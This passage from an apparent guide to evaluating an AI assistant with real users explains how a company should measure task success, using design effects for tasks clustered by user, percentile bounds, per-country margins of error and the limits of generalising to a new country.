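| Live component | All 200 people use the frozen assistant themselves. Another 200 do the same kinds of task with whatever they would otherwise use |
| Success measure | A check of the outcome, and separately the user's own judgement |
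| Results to report | The mean, the 10th percentile across users, the result for each country, and the score on first tasks alone |

The company should count abandoned tasks as failures, because the people the assistant serves worst may be the most likely to leave. It needs both an automatic check and the user's own judgement of success, because the two can disagree. In Zhou and colleagues' study, users judged 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Another person's opinion is a poor substitute for the user's. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that even trained raters agreed only moderately about personalised answers.

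Suppose the correlation between two tasks by the same user is 0.2. This is about twice the figure in the earlier EEG example, so it is a cautious choice. The design effect is

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2 = 5.8

and 5,000 / 5.8 ≈ 860. The 5,000 tasks carry as much information about the average as 860 tasks from 860 different people. If the assistant completes 70% of them, the 95% margin is about ±3.1 points, compared with ±1.3 if the company wrongly treated all the tasks as independent. The difference from the comparison group would have a margin of just over ±4 points.

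Giving the same 200 users more tasks would add little, because even unlimited tasks would provide no more information than 200 / 0.2 = 1,000 independent tasks. Spreading the 5,000 tasks over 500 people, with ten each, would raise the equivalent number of independent tasks from about 860 to nearly 1,800.

To estimate the 10th percentile, the company ranks the 200 people by score. About 20 of them will fall below the population's 10th percentile, but it could be as few as 13 by chance, so the 13th-lowest score is a cautious lower bound for that percentile. If that score is 36%, the company can say with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten new users would score 36% or more on a similar set of 25 tasks. This holds even if the scores don't follow a normal curve, but only if new users come from the same six countries in the same proportions.

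Results for single countries are much less precise. If 33 people each do 25 tasks and the success rate is 70%, the margin of error is about ±7.5 points. The company should publish these figures with their margins and avoid ranking countries that differ by only a few points.

The results from the 200 people provide little evidence about a seventh country, because the sample size for that claim is six countries. Even if the countries are exchangeable, a seventh has a 1/7 probability, about 14%, of scoring below all six. In practice they are unlikely to be exchangeable, because companies tend to launch first where they expect the product to work well. This makes the risk in the next country higher.
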